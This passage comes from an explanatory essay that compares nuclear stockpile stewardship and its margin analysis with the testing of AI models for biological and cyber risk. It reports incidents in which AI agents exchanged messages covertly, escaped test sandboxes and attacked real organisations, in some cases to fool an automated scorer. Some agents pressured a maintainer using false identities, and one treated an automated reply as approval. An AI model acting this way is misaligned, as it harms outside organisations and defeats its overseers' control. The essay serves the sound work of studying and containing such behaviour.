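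On 5 December 2022 the laser delivered 2.05 megajoules to the target and fusion released 3.15, about as much energy as three-quarters of a kilogram of TNT. Later shots released more, including one in April 2025 that produced 8.6 megajoules from about 2.1. These figures exclude the roughly 300 megajoules of electricity the laser uses per shot.

Scientists measure the neutrons, X-rays and energy that come out. In other experiments they use the laser to squeeze samples of material, including nuclear material, to pressures like those in a nuclear explosion. They use the results to check the code's treatment of X-rays in hot matter, its data on materials under extreme conditions, and its calculation of how fusion starts and spreads. The experiments do not test the fission stage or the behaviour of a whole weapon. A one-kiloton explosion releases about 4.2 million megajoules, nearly 500,000 times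 the energy of the April 2025 shot.

Miller, who used to manage the programme that built NIF, argues that ignition supports the whole stewardship approach, because scientists solved a very hard problem with the same combination of simulation, measurement and materials science. This is decent evidence, since failure would be public and the attempt did fail for years before it succeeded. Expert forecasts of ignition were less impressive. A 1997 National Academies report said that ignition "appears likely", but according to Miller, who cites the physicist John Lindl, the Academies privately gave it even odds.

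### Ageing plutonium

The United States made most of its pits before 1990. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so only about 0.14% of it decays in 50 years, and the loss hardly matters. But each decay releases a helium nucleus and drives the remaining uranium atom through the metal, which knocks thousands of atoms out of place, though most settle back. The helium collects in tiny bubbles, and the metal's density or strength may slowly change.

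To study how plutonium ages over decades, scientists mix in plutonium-238, which decays about 275 times faster than the plutonium-239 used in weapons. Replacing 5% of the metal makes the mixture decay about 15 times faster, so four years produce about 60 years' worth of decay. Decay damages the metal, but the damage also heals at its own rate. A sample that takes 60 years of damage in four years has had only four years to heal, so it may exaggerate some changes and miss slower ones. Scientists therefore also measure metal from old pits, though none of it is close to a century old.

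Los Alamos and Livermore used such measurements to estimate how long pits would last. JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the government, reviewed the estimates in 2006 and concluded that most types would last at least 100 years. In 2012 Livermore reported no unexpected changes in samples aged to the equivalent of 150 years. JASON was more guarded in 2019. It saw no impending problem but thought the laboratories had given research on ageing too little priority, and it urged the government to restart pit production as soon as possible. Miller's judgement that the risks have been minimal came six years later.

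Scientists calculate all of these lifetimes. They measure how the metal changes, put those changes into the code and find the age at which the weapon would stop working properly. The experiments check the code's inputs but not the lifetimes it produces.

### Knowledge tests in biology

In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the molecular biologist Steph Guerra says testing the end-to-end risk that an AI model will help someone make a biological weapon is really hard, so researchers rely on "snapshots" of where it might help. She adds that getting information from a model is one small step. An attacker would still have to obtain materials, make the agent and release it.

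The cheapest way to measure what a model can do at a given time is to ask it a set of questions. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* describes the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about laboratory work that has gone wrong. Three dozen leading experts took portions of it and averaged 22%, while the latest models score between 55% and 61% without human help. Models had already passed the experts by early 2025, when OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of them on questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026).

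These scores show that a model has relevant knowledge and can apply it to a written question, but they depend heavily on how testers pose the question. *LABBench2* (2026), a harder version of an earlier benchmark of biology research, asks for written answers instead of multiple-choice ones and often requires the model to find a document or work from a file. Accuracy was 26% to 46% lower than on the earlier version, depending on the model.

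Developers can also test models on harmless laboratory work that any biologist might do. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks in which an AI agent interprets raw data from routine experiments, some of which failed or produced ambiguous images. But the agent does these tasks at a computer. Making something in a laboratory also takes manual work and tacit knowledge, the know-how that people usually get from practice.

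### Measuring uplift

Uplift is the difference that an AI model makes to what a person can do. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, define it as a ratio:

U = performance with AI / performance without AI

The people without AI must have the internet and other ordinary tools, or the comparison will overstate how much the model helps. Vaccaro and colleagues also want researchers to test the model alone, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the people using it contributed anything or just passed on its answers.

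The ratio is easy to understand but does not show the starting success rate. An increase from 1% to 5% gives U = 5, as does an increase from 15% to 75%. If nobody succeeds without AI, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that the model has made a new ability possible. They list nine earlier evaluations of harmful tasks, mostly on biological or chemical weapons. The ratios reported in these evaluations ranged from 0.94 to 2.5. Four of the nine did not give the number of participants.

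*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger effect for work done at computers. Fifty-seven people with little biology experience worked on problems from eight sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those who could use AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also beat experts without it on three of the four sets that had expert scores, but the comparison is loose because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the most out of the models.

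### A trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a trial in a real laboratory for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The trial lasted eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions.

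Participants worked alone, using harmless materials, on five tasks that together represented the work of building a virus. They were told the goals but had to work out the methods and choose the supplies themselves. The AI group had the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI. The people who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, was one of the trial's two funders but had no authority over the design.

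The trial's preregistered main outcome was completion of the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group and five in the internet group completed them. Because these numbers were small, the researchers afterwards fitted a statistical model that pooled the results of all five tasks.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
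| Same outcome, estimated from pooled data | | | 1.32 (0.69–2.35) |
| Success on a typical task, estimated from pooled data | | | 1.42 (0.74–2.62) |

The pooled estimates favour AI but are consistent with no effect. Other results also suggest a modest benefit. On the easiest core task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. AI seems to have helped people start the tasks and get further through them, without helping many more people finish.

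Between the second week and the eighth, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping them, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as the most useful resource. Within the AI group, people who used the models more did no better on the easiest core task.

### What the null result rules out

A trial that finds no clear difference may still rule out a large one. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend using an equivalence test to check whether the data exclude every effect big enough to matter. They give a fivefold uplift as an example of the smallest such effect. The trial is informative by that standard, because the interval for the core tasks ends at 2.62, which is below fivefold.

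The trial's result is much weaker evidence against a smaller effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish, and far fewer did. If the models had doubled the odds of finishing, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a post by the team that ran the trial, explains that finishing requires success at every core task, so the chances of success at each task multiply and one or two lucky participants can change the result. Single tasks provide more successes to count but are less direct evidence about the whole sequence.

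The result also applies only to those models and those people. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined a core task that began with choosing materials, which participants could do entirely at a computer. Participants' notebooks showed that only 29 people in the AI group had used the right materials and the right method in their last attempt. Of those 29, 12 finished the task, so about 41% of the people who could have succeeded did. The original analysis had compared the 12 with the 56 people it counted as having requested the right materials, which made manual skill look like the main obstacle, but many of the 56 had requested wrong materials as well.

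Rodriguez and colleagues blame the models for much of this, and say that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. If better advice had led all 60 people who requested any materials to the right choice, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 would have finished the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. The reanalysis comes from RAND and SecureBio, which develops tests of dangerous biological knowledge. Still, it identifies a specific obstacle that newer models could remove.

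Other features of the trial could make it understate or overstate the risk. A determined attacker might be more skilled at using AI than the participants, or have more than eight weeks. But the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and ready supplies, and the researchers had simplified some tasks and separated them from one another. An attacker would also usually face the safety filters, though Guerra's team found it cheap and easy to remove the safeguards from models that anyone can download.

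Inexperience may also be less of a barrier than people assume. More than half of the internet group completed a task the researchers had expected beginners to find hard. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) warn against relying on lack of laboratory experience for security in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*. The trial gives their warning some support, although very few people in either group completed the core sequence.

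Nobody appears to have published a similar laboratory trial with 2026 models. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a trial with 157 participants that applied the same method to hacking.

### From a harmless task to a harmful one

The half-size device reproduces the motion of the full-size one because both obey the same equation. Biology trials have no equation that converts uplift on a harmless task into uplift on a harmful one. Vaccaro and colleagues propose a statistical substitute, in which researchers would score each task on features such as complexity, required expertise and materials, calculate how similar two tasks are, and test whether uplift on one predicts uplift on the other. They suggest accepting a stand-in task if it explains more than a quarter of the variation in performance on similar tasks, which could leave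 almost three-quarters unexplained.

In the paper's example, which uses invented numbers, a harmless task with a similarity of 0.78 to the harmful one has an 88% chance of being a valid stand-in for it. But with the same numbers, the formula gives even a task with no similarity a 68% chance. Real numbers would have to come from measurements, and the paper's procedure requires measuring uplift on the harmful tasks too. Researchers could instead fit the formula to pairs of harmless tasks, but they would then have to assume that it also holds for harmful ones.

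Researchers can at least check whether one safe measure predicts another. The computer-based study and the laboratory trial used overlapping sets of models. The studies' ratios were 4.16 and 1.42 respectively, with 95% intervals that do not quite overlap. The comparison is rough because the tasks, participants and measures of success all differed, but it suggests that performance at a computer is a poor guide to performance in a laboratory. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall reports a similar gap among professional researchers, who use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory.

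The last step, from laboratory uplift to danger for the public, depends on expert judgement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a hypothetical fivefold uplift in a repeat of the trial with a doubling of the likelihood of an outbreak caused by people. Their estimates of the risk moved closer together after they saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts, but nobody has data to check whether those estimates were right.

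A low score on a knowledge test used to be good evidence that a model was low-risk, because a model that could not answer the questions could hardly guide a beginner through the work. The best models now outscore the experts, so developers can no longer use the tests to show that a model is low-risk. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training to develop biological weapons.

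## Simulated environments for testing AI agents

To test whether an AI agent could break into a company, testers can build an imitation company and let the agent attack it. Because the agent can damage only the testers' own machines, it can attempt the whole harmful task, which nobody allows in biology. The damage is contained only while the imitation stays sealed off from outside systems, and in 2026 agents in several such tests reached real organisations.

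### How a cyber range works

The simplest hacking tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which an agent must exploit a weakness in a target system to recover a hidden piece of data, called the flag. AISI at first adapted public challenges. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explains that these were too simple and unrealistic, and barely reflected how defenders monitor a network. They also became too easy. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, no model could complete an expert-level challenge before April 2025, and a year later Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts.

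A real cyberattack takes dozens of steps across many machines, so AISI now builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of computers and services. In most of them, experts have planted a chain of weaknesses that leads from the first foothold to the final goal.

A test on a range starts with written instructions. In one test, AISI told the agent to act as a security expert, listed the simulated networks it could attack and some systems it had to leave alone, and asked it to retrieve a flag. The agent works from a computer inside the sandbox and decides for itself what to do next until it succeeds or reaches its text limit, which was 100 million tokens on AISI's first ranges. Testers record how often the agent reaches the end of the chain and how many steps it completes, so they can see progress before any model finishes.

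Testers usually switch off some of the safeguards, so the agent in the range is more dangerous than the one customers can use. Developers' public models have classifiers, which are filters that detect and block hacking attempts. If a classifier stops the agent at the second step, testers don't learn whether it could have completed the other thirty. They need to know because somebody might later steal the model or find a way around the filter. OpenAI gives a similar reason for testing without classifiers, saying it needs to know the full extent of a model's abilities so that it can design suitable safeguards.

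### Range results in 2026

AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, imitates a corporate network that an attacker can take over in 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps over ten attempts, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A second range, Cooling Tower, represents a site with industrial equipment. Mythos Preview failed there in April, but it got stuck among the ordinary office computers, so the result was weak evidence of whether it could attack the equipment. In May, AISI tested a newer version of the same model, which completed both ranges.

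| Range | Model | Runs completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (April) | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version (May) | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 (May) | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version (May) | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra (December) | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra (December) | 12 of 12 |
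| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol (December) | none |

Ten runs are too few for precise comparisons. If the two versions of Mythos Preview had been equally good at The Last Ones, a gap as wide as 3 completions against 6 would appear by chance more than a third of the time. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, which is better evidence that it had improved. AISI first reported 2 completions in 10 for GPT-5.5, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, so that model's score has changed too. Scores on The Last Ones were still rising when the models reached the 100-million-token limit, so all these figures are best read as minimums.

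### How a range differs from a defended network

The Last Ones and Cooling Tower are small networks without defenders or defensive software. The agent starts with access to them and is not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access, but could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

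Leaving out alarms can greatly raise an agent's success rate in a long attack. Suppose that an agent always completes the 32 steps when nobody is watching. If defenders have a 5% chance of noticing and stopping it at each step, it succeeds 0.95^32 of the time, or about 19%. A failed run in a range also doesn't affect later runs. An agent that succeeds in 30% of its runs has an 83% chance of at least one success in five, but against a real company the first failure might alert the defenders and spoil the other four attempts.

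AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which has no planted route. Its protections include automated defensive software on the computers and a separate machine for administrators. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December, AISI announced that two had. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI's earlier forecasts had also underestimated how fast cyber ability would improve, but by less.

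Zero Energy still lacks many features of a real network. No security team, human or AI, responded to the attack. Some standard protections were turned off because they did not work well in a simulated network, and the software lacked the latest security updates. The network had no real users and no cloud services, which most organisations depend on. AISI also made a setup mistake that gave the models more initial access than intended. Mathur writes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI plans to test future models from two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside.

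Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also said many live networks may be less secure than Zero Energy, and that he thought it possible, perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. A range can therefore be harder to break into than some real networks and easier than others, and nobody has published a way to convert range scores into success rates against real organisations.

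### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using ExploitGym to measure the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. In each ExploitGym task, an agent has to exploit a given software flaw. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate them from one another and from the internet.

Some of the agents found a way to exchange messages, and some reached the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. It also found that about 700 of these agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own code on 41 of the company's production servers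 and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI's agents also broke into OpenAI itself and could read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

METR found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers to the test. Their written reasoning shows that they expected an automated scorer to check how they had obtained each answer, and they attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on any such check.

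METR's counts are approximate. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts, far too much to read, so they had AI agents they describe as often unreliable do much of the analysis. Their data was also missing a small part of the activity.

OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. In late May, one of its teams noticed that agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. A monitoring tool raised an alert about an ExploitGym run on 27 June, and the staff on duty let the run continue. On 5 July OpenAI took a compromised internal service offline. It resumed its cyber evaluations two days later, and agents were on the internet again the day after that. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected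 OpenAI's data, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible.

### Three breached organisations and 19 unsanctioned actions

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to investigate its own tests. On 30 July it disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the access to an outside tester's mistake, which left the test environment connected to the internet. The models therefore did not have to break out of the environment to reach those systems. In one case the fictional target had the same name as a real website.

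OpenAI (2026) described a very similar case at Irregular, a company that tests models for several developers. The model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but it did, and it broke into a real site whose address matched that of the invented target. According to Axios, Meta also disclosed that its models had hacked real systems during testing.

According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute deliberately gave agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It was comparing two ranges, using seven models and 122 runs. In 10 of those runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

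In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It created several false identities and used them to press the maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real harm, though it admits that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and only because people were vigilant. On 28 July, three days after the activity began, AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic and ended all the runs within an hour.

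Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of the 43 runs it took part in (21%). Sol did so in 1 of 35 (3%), and both of its out-of-bounds actions came from that run. But the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with accounts that later agents found and used, and Sol reused access that another company's agent had left exposed. The 21% may partly reflect one agent's behaviour spreading to others, and an agent on a clean network might misbehave less often.

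### Causes

Many of the tasks were impossible, or appeared to be. The experts who built ExploitGym suspected that some of its tasks had no solution, and Forlini reports that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another came from the hardest 22%. In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to conclude that it could succeed only by going beyond the permitted scope. Impossible tasks can't fully explain this behavior, because other agents exceeded the scope even when they had everything they needed.

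Training may have taught the models to look for such ways around a task. OpenAI found that during one training run, agents increasingly learned to exploit parts of their environment when their proper tools were missing or broken, and were sometimes rewarded for it. To test the idea, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments in which cheating had earned rewards or could have done so, then put it into simulations based partly on the July incidents. The model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated companies. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree. This is good evidence that rewarding cheating can produce such behaviour, but Anthropic offers it only as a partial explanation of the actual incidents.

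The instructions were also incomplete or false. AISI had not told its agents to leave outsiders alone, because it was unclear whether models trained to behave well needed that instruction. Anthropic had told its models that their environment was simulated and had no internet connection. When the models found evidence to the contrary, they may have interpreted it to fit what they had been told. Neither organisation has yet determined how far the models understood that they were acting on real systems.

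Above all, the testers relied on too little protection. Anthropic says it depended largely on one layer of defence, the correct configuration of the test environment. AISI had once judged open internet access an acceptable risk and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. Both did most of their monitoring after the fact. OpenAI received warnings in time but did not act on them.

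### Pauses and new rules

AISI stopped all related evaluations on the day it discovered the problem and cut off internal access to the most capable models. Irregular also paused its evaluations. Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and, more briefly, its internal cyber evaluations. For several weeks, it suspended the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards by trial and error.

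According to Axios, OpenAI paused some of its work on models and delayed the release of Astra while it reviewed its safety practices. Its plan to prevent a repeat includes stricter isolation, regular attempts to break its own defences, wider monitoring of agents' written reasoning, and a central team to handle incidents.

Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices:

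- Run cyber evaluations in a hardened sandbox with no internet access by default, and check the seal before each evaluation.
- Beforehand, have the model itself try to escape, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds.
- Confirm that the task can be solved.
- State limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", and not as claims about the environment, which may turn out to be false.
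- Monitor the agent's reasoning, actions and network traffic as it works, and end the run if it goes out of scope.

AISI adopted similar measures. Its staff must now justify internet access for each evaluation, and it is adding monitoring that can block an action before it takes effect.

By 31 August Anthropic had resumed internal and external cyber evaluations and most of its reinforcement learning, though some high-risk training environments had not yet been manually reviewed. AISI ran all its Zero Energy tests without internet access. In September the Australian prime minister confirmed another incident, in which an OpenAI agent had broken into his country's Medicare statistics portal, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

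### Attacks that nobody requested

Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI drew on earlier incidents to test whether the new model would behave the same way. This time AISI also simulated the internet, including the outside developers and their projects. It wanted to know whether the agent would attack targets outside the permitted scope, rather than whether it could solve a range.

GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches its target through software the target uses, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. AISI then rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to the listed local systems, but Astra still occasionally completed such an attack. Astra often requested permission first, which the other two models never did. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had written in its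 reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

OpenAI's tests ranked the models the other way round. In one of them, Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Both results may be right, since the tests put the models in different situations. AISI's percentages also count completed attacks, so a model may score lower because it is less skilled, not because it is less willing. That can't explain the whole difference, because AISI found that Astra also carried out more unsanctioned activity overall. A developer that ran only one of these tests would have wrongly predicted the result of the other.

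AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation of its result, since Astra may have acted differently after noticing signs that it was in a simulation. AISI also notes that replaying past incidents can reveal only kinds of failure that someone has already seen.

### Realism against containment

AISI gave its agents internet access to get better data, which is much the same reason the Castle Bravo scientists put their device on a reef. In both cases, that choice also made the harm worse. A test without the internet may underestimate what an attacker with access could do, and a crude imitation of the internet may change how the agent behaves. But each addition that makes the imitation more realistic also gives the agent more opportunities to affect the real world.

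Like sandboxes, subcritical experiments give up realism for safety, but physics limits what can happen in a subcritical experiment. A sandbox is software, which contains mistakes that the agent inside may be very good at finding. The sandbox also becomes less reliable as the model improves, so the models that most need testing are the hardest to test safely.

An escape becomes more likely as the number of runs grows. Suppose a sandbox has two layers of protection, and each independently fails in 1% of runs. Both fail in only one run in 10,000, but over 20,000 runs the chance of at least one escape is about 86%. Real layers are rarely independent. OpenAI's agents obtained credentials belonging to one of the tools that monitored them, and once one agent had found a way out, it could share it with the others. Having the model try to escape beforehand helps, but by the 3/n bound, a hundred failed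 attempts are still consistent with a 3% chance of escape per attempt. The result also applies only to that model and that sandbox.

Testers can avoid part of the trade-off. They can add defenders, cloud services and simulated users to a range without connecting it to anything outside. They can also let the model show its full ability while a separate monitor watches for attempts to leave the range. OpenAI says the guardrails on its public products would have recognised the Hugging Face activity as unsafe, so it probably could have switched off the filters that hide ability and still kept a safeguard to stop the run. When a model succeeds in a closed range, as both Astra models did, the lack of internet access hardly weakens the evidence that it is dangerous.

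Even a perfectly sealed test can produce dangerous results. Some testers use real software because planted weaknesses are a poor substitute for unknown ones. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra found several previously unknown flaws in widely used software and mobile systems. Anyone who obtained the records of such a test could use those flaws against real people until the software makers fixed them, so testers have to protect the results as well as contain the agent.

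A failure in a closed range is much weaker evidence of safety. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, yet agents running on Sol took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They had advantages the range lacked, including internet access, exposed passwords, and the help of hundreds of other agents, many running on the more capable research model. The incidents were in effect unplanned live tests, and they revealed a danger that Sol's score on Zero Energy would not have shown.

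## Margins and uncertainties

A calculated yield or a test score is of little use unless we know how far it is from the value at which the verdict changes (the margin) and how wrong both values might be (the uncertainty). American weapons scientists compare the margin with the uncertainty using a method called Quantification of Margins and Uncertainties, or QMU, which Los Alamos and Livermore began developing in 2001. Eardley, Abarbanel and colleagues (2005) reviewed the method in *Quantifications of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)* for JASON, the group that also advised on ageing plutonium. They recall that many people saw the laboratories' science in the 1990s as "a giant sandbox", with no clear connection to the condition of the weapons.

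### A spark and a cliff

The JASON scientists use a petrol engine to explain the method. Let x be the energy of the spark in a cylinder, and R the energy that the burning fuel releases. If the spark is strong enough, the fuel burns, and R hardly depends on x. If the spark is too weak, nothing burns. In a narrow range between the two, which JASON calls a cliff, R falls steeply as x decreases. The threshold is the value of x at which R equals the minimum the engine needs.

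Engineers usually estimate the effect of an uncertain input by multiplying its uncertainty by the slope of the output:

δR ≈ (∂R/∂x) δx

The formula works where R changes smoothly. Well above the threshold, the slope is almost zero, so the formula predicts that a weaker spark makes almost no difference. This holds until the spark falls below the threshold and the engine stops. To foresee the failure, engineers have to know how far x is from the threshold.

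JASON calls ignition a gate because in practice it matters only whether the process gets through it. A nuclear explosion passes through a series of gates, including one at which the primary must release at least the minimum energy needed to drive the secondary.

### The ratio

The National Academies committee that reviewed the simulation codes in 2009 also reviewed QMU, and set out its simplest form. V is the best estimate of a quantity, such as the primary's yield, at the low end of the range for which the weapon was designed. T is the best estimate of the threshold. The margin is the distance between them:

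M = V − T

The true value may be lower than V by as much as U1, and the true threshold may be higher than T by as much as U2. Either error would shrink the margin, so the committee adds them:

U = U1 + U2

Suppose V is 10, T is 6, U1 is 1.5 and U2 is 1. Then M = 4, U = 2.5 and M/U = 1.6. In the worst case that these estimates allow, the quantity is 8.5 and the threshold is 7, so the weapon still works with 1.5 to spare. Whenever M/U is above 1, the quantity stays above the threshold even in this worst case. The laboratories want the ratio to be well above 1 because U is itself only an estimate.

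JASON also subtracts U in its definition of the margin, so M = V − U − T. The same device then has a margin of 1.5 and a ratio of 0.6. JASON's ratio is always 1 lower than the committee's, so anyone comparing two published ratios has to check which definition each is based on.

The laboratories can improve the ratio by increasing M or reducing U, so they can use it to decide where to spend money. They can also track it over time. In the committee's example, designers calculate how M/U changes as the gas in a weapon's gas bottle ages, and replace the bottle before the ratio gets too low. JASON warns that a change meant to increase the margin may also add uncertainty, because the altered weapon differs more from anything the laboratories have tested.

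### Two meanings of 10%

The committee describes two hypothetical scenarios that M/U cannot distinguish. In Scenario A, designers understand the physics very well, but the factory works to loose tolerances and 10% of the weapons will fail. In Scenario B, all the weapons are nearly identical, but designers are unsure about some property of the materials, so there is a 90% chance that every weapon works and a 10% chance that none does.

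A single weapon has a 90% chance of working in either scenario. If a commander uses two, the chance that at least one works rises to 99% in Scenario A but stays at 90% in Scenario B. A single nuclear test would show whether the other weapons work in Scenario B, but would reveal almost nothing about them in Scenario A.

The committee wants the laboratories to report both kinds of uncertainty, variation between weapons and ignorance about all of them, using what risk analysts call the probability of frequency. For Scenario A, they would report near certainty that 90% of the weapons work. For Scenario B, they would report a 90% probability that all of them work and a 10% probability that none do. Pilch, Trucano and Helton (2006), of Sandia, the laboratory responsible for a warhead's non-nuclear parts, call for the same in *Ideas Underlying Quantification of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)*.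 They object that a ratio doesn't show decision-makers how much of U is variation and how much is ignorance. In practice, both are usually present and hard to separate.

### Objections

Converting M/U into a probability requires knowing what U means. In 2009 the laboratories had no accepted rule on whether it stood for one standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) or two. The device with a margin of 4 has an M/U of 1.6 under either definition, but its chance of failure depends on which one applies. Suppose its two errors are independent and follow the bell-shaped normal distribution. If 1.5 and 1 are one standard deviation each, the combined standard deviation is √(1.5² + 1²), or about 1.8, and the chance of failure is about 1.3%. If they are two standard deviations each, the combined standard deviation is about 0.9, and the chance of failure is about 1 in 220,000.

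The laboratories answered that they meant U1 and U2 to cover the whole range of possible error. The committee pointed out that it may be difficult to show that they do, because some quantities may have long tails, so very large errors are rare but not negligible. JASON's example of a long-tailed distribution is the Lorentzian, which resembles a bell curve in the middle but falls off much more slowly. Suppose that the margin, before subtracting anything, is three times U. If U is the standard deviation of a normal distribution, the chance of failure is about 0.13%. If U is the half-width of a Lorentzian (the distance from its centre to where the curve is half as high), the chance is about 10%, and the margin would have to be over 200 times U to reduce it to 0.13%.

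JASON describes the tail as the chance that something is "broken". Aircraft engineers have made that chance extremely small in some systems through cautious design, redundancy and long experience. There are too few data on the nuclear parts of a warhead to measure the tail, so scientists estimate it from simulations and expert judgement.

The method also covers only the gates and failures that somebody has thought of. In 2009 the committee found the laboratories' list of gates incomplete. If the lithium-7 account of Castle Bravo is right, the bomb's designers could have calculated a comfortable ratio for every reaction they considered and still have underestimated the yield by a factor of more than two.

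JASON suggested a crude way to allow for such mistakes by counting how often nuclear tests had surprised the experts. From informal conversations at the laboratories, it estimated about 24 surprises in nearly 1,200 tests, or 2%, and proposed that a historian from outside the weapons programme make a proper count. JASON thought this rate was probably too high for today's weapons, which designers have analysed more carefully, but even a tenth of it would be far above 1 in 220,000. The same problem affects all very small calculated risks. Under Ord and colleagues' formula, once M/U is high enough, the remaining danger comes almost entirely from errors outside the calculation.

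Another worry is false precision. Some younger designers told JASON they feared an endless search for "impossibly quantitative answers to ill-posed questions". The committee found that replacing M and U with full probability distributions, as had been proposed, would not remove the problem. In the calculations it saw, scientists had assumed that every input value within a chosen range was equally likely, so the width of the result depended on which inputs they varied and how widely. Pilch and colleagues conclude that QMU should inform decisions but not determine them, because other knowledge and considerations always matter.

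These objections are strong when M/U is used to judge whether a weapon is sound, but weaker when it is used to keep track of what people know. Under the committee's definition of the margin, a ratio of 0.5 is a warning whether U means one standard deviation, two, or the whole range of possible error. The disputes matter most for ratios between about 1 and 3, where the meaning of U can determine whether a weapon looks sound.

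### QMU in practice

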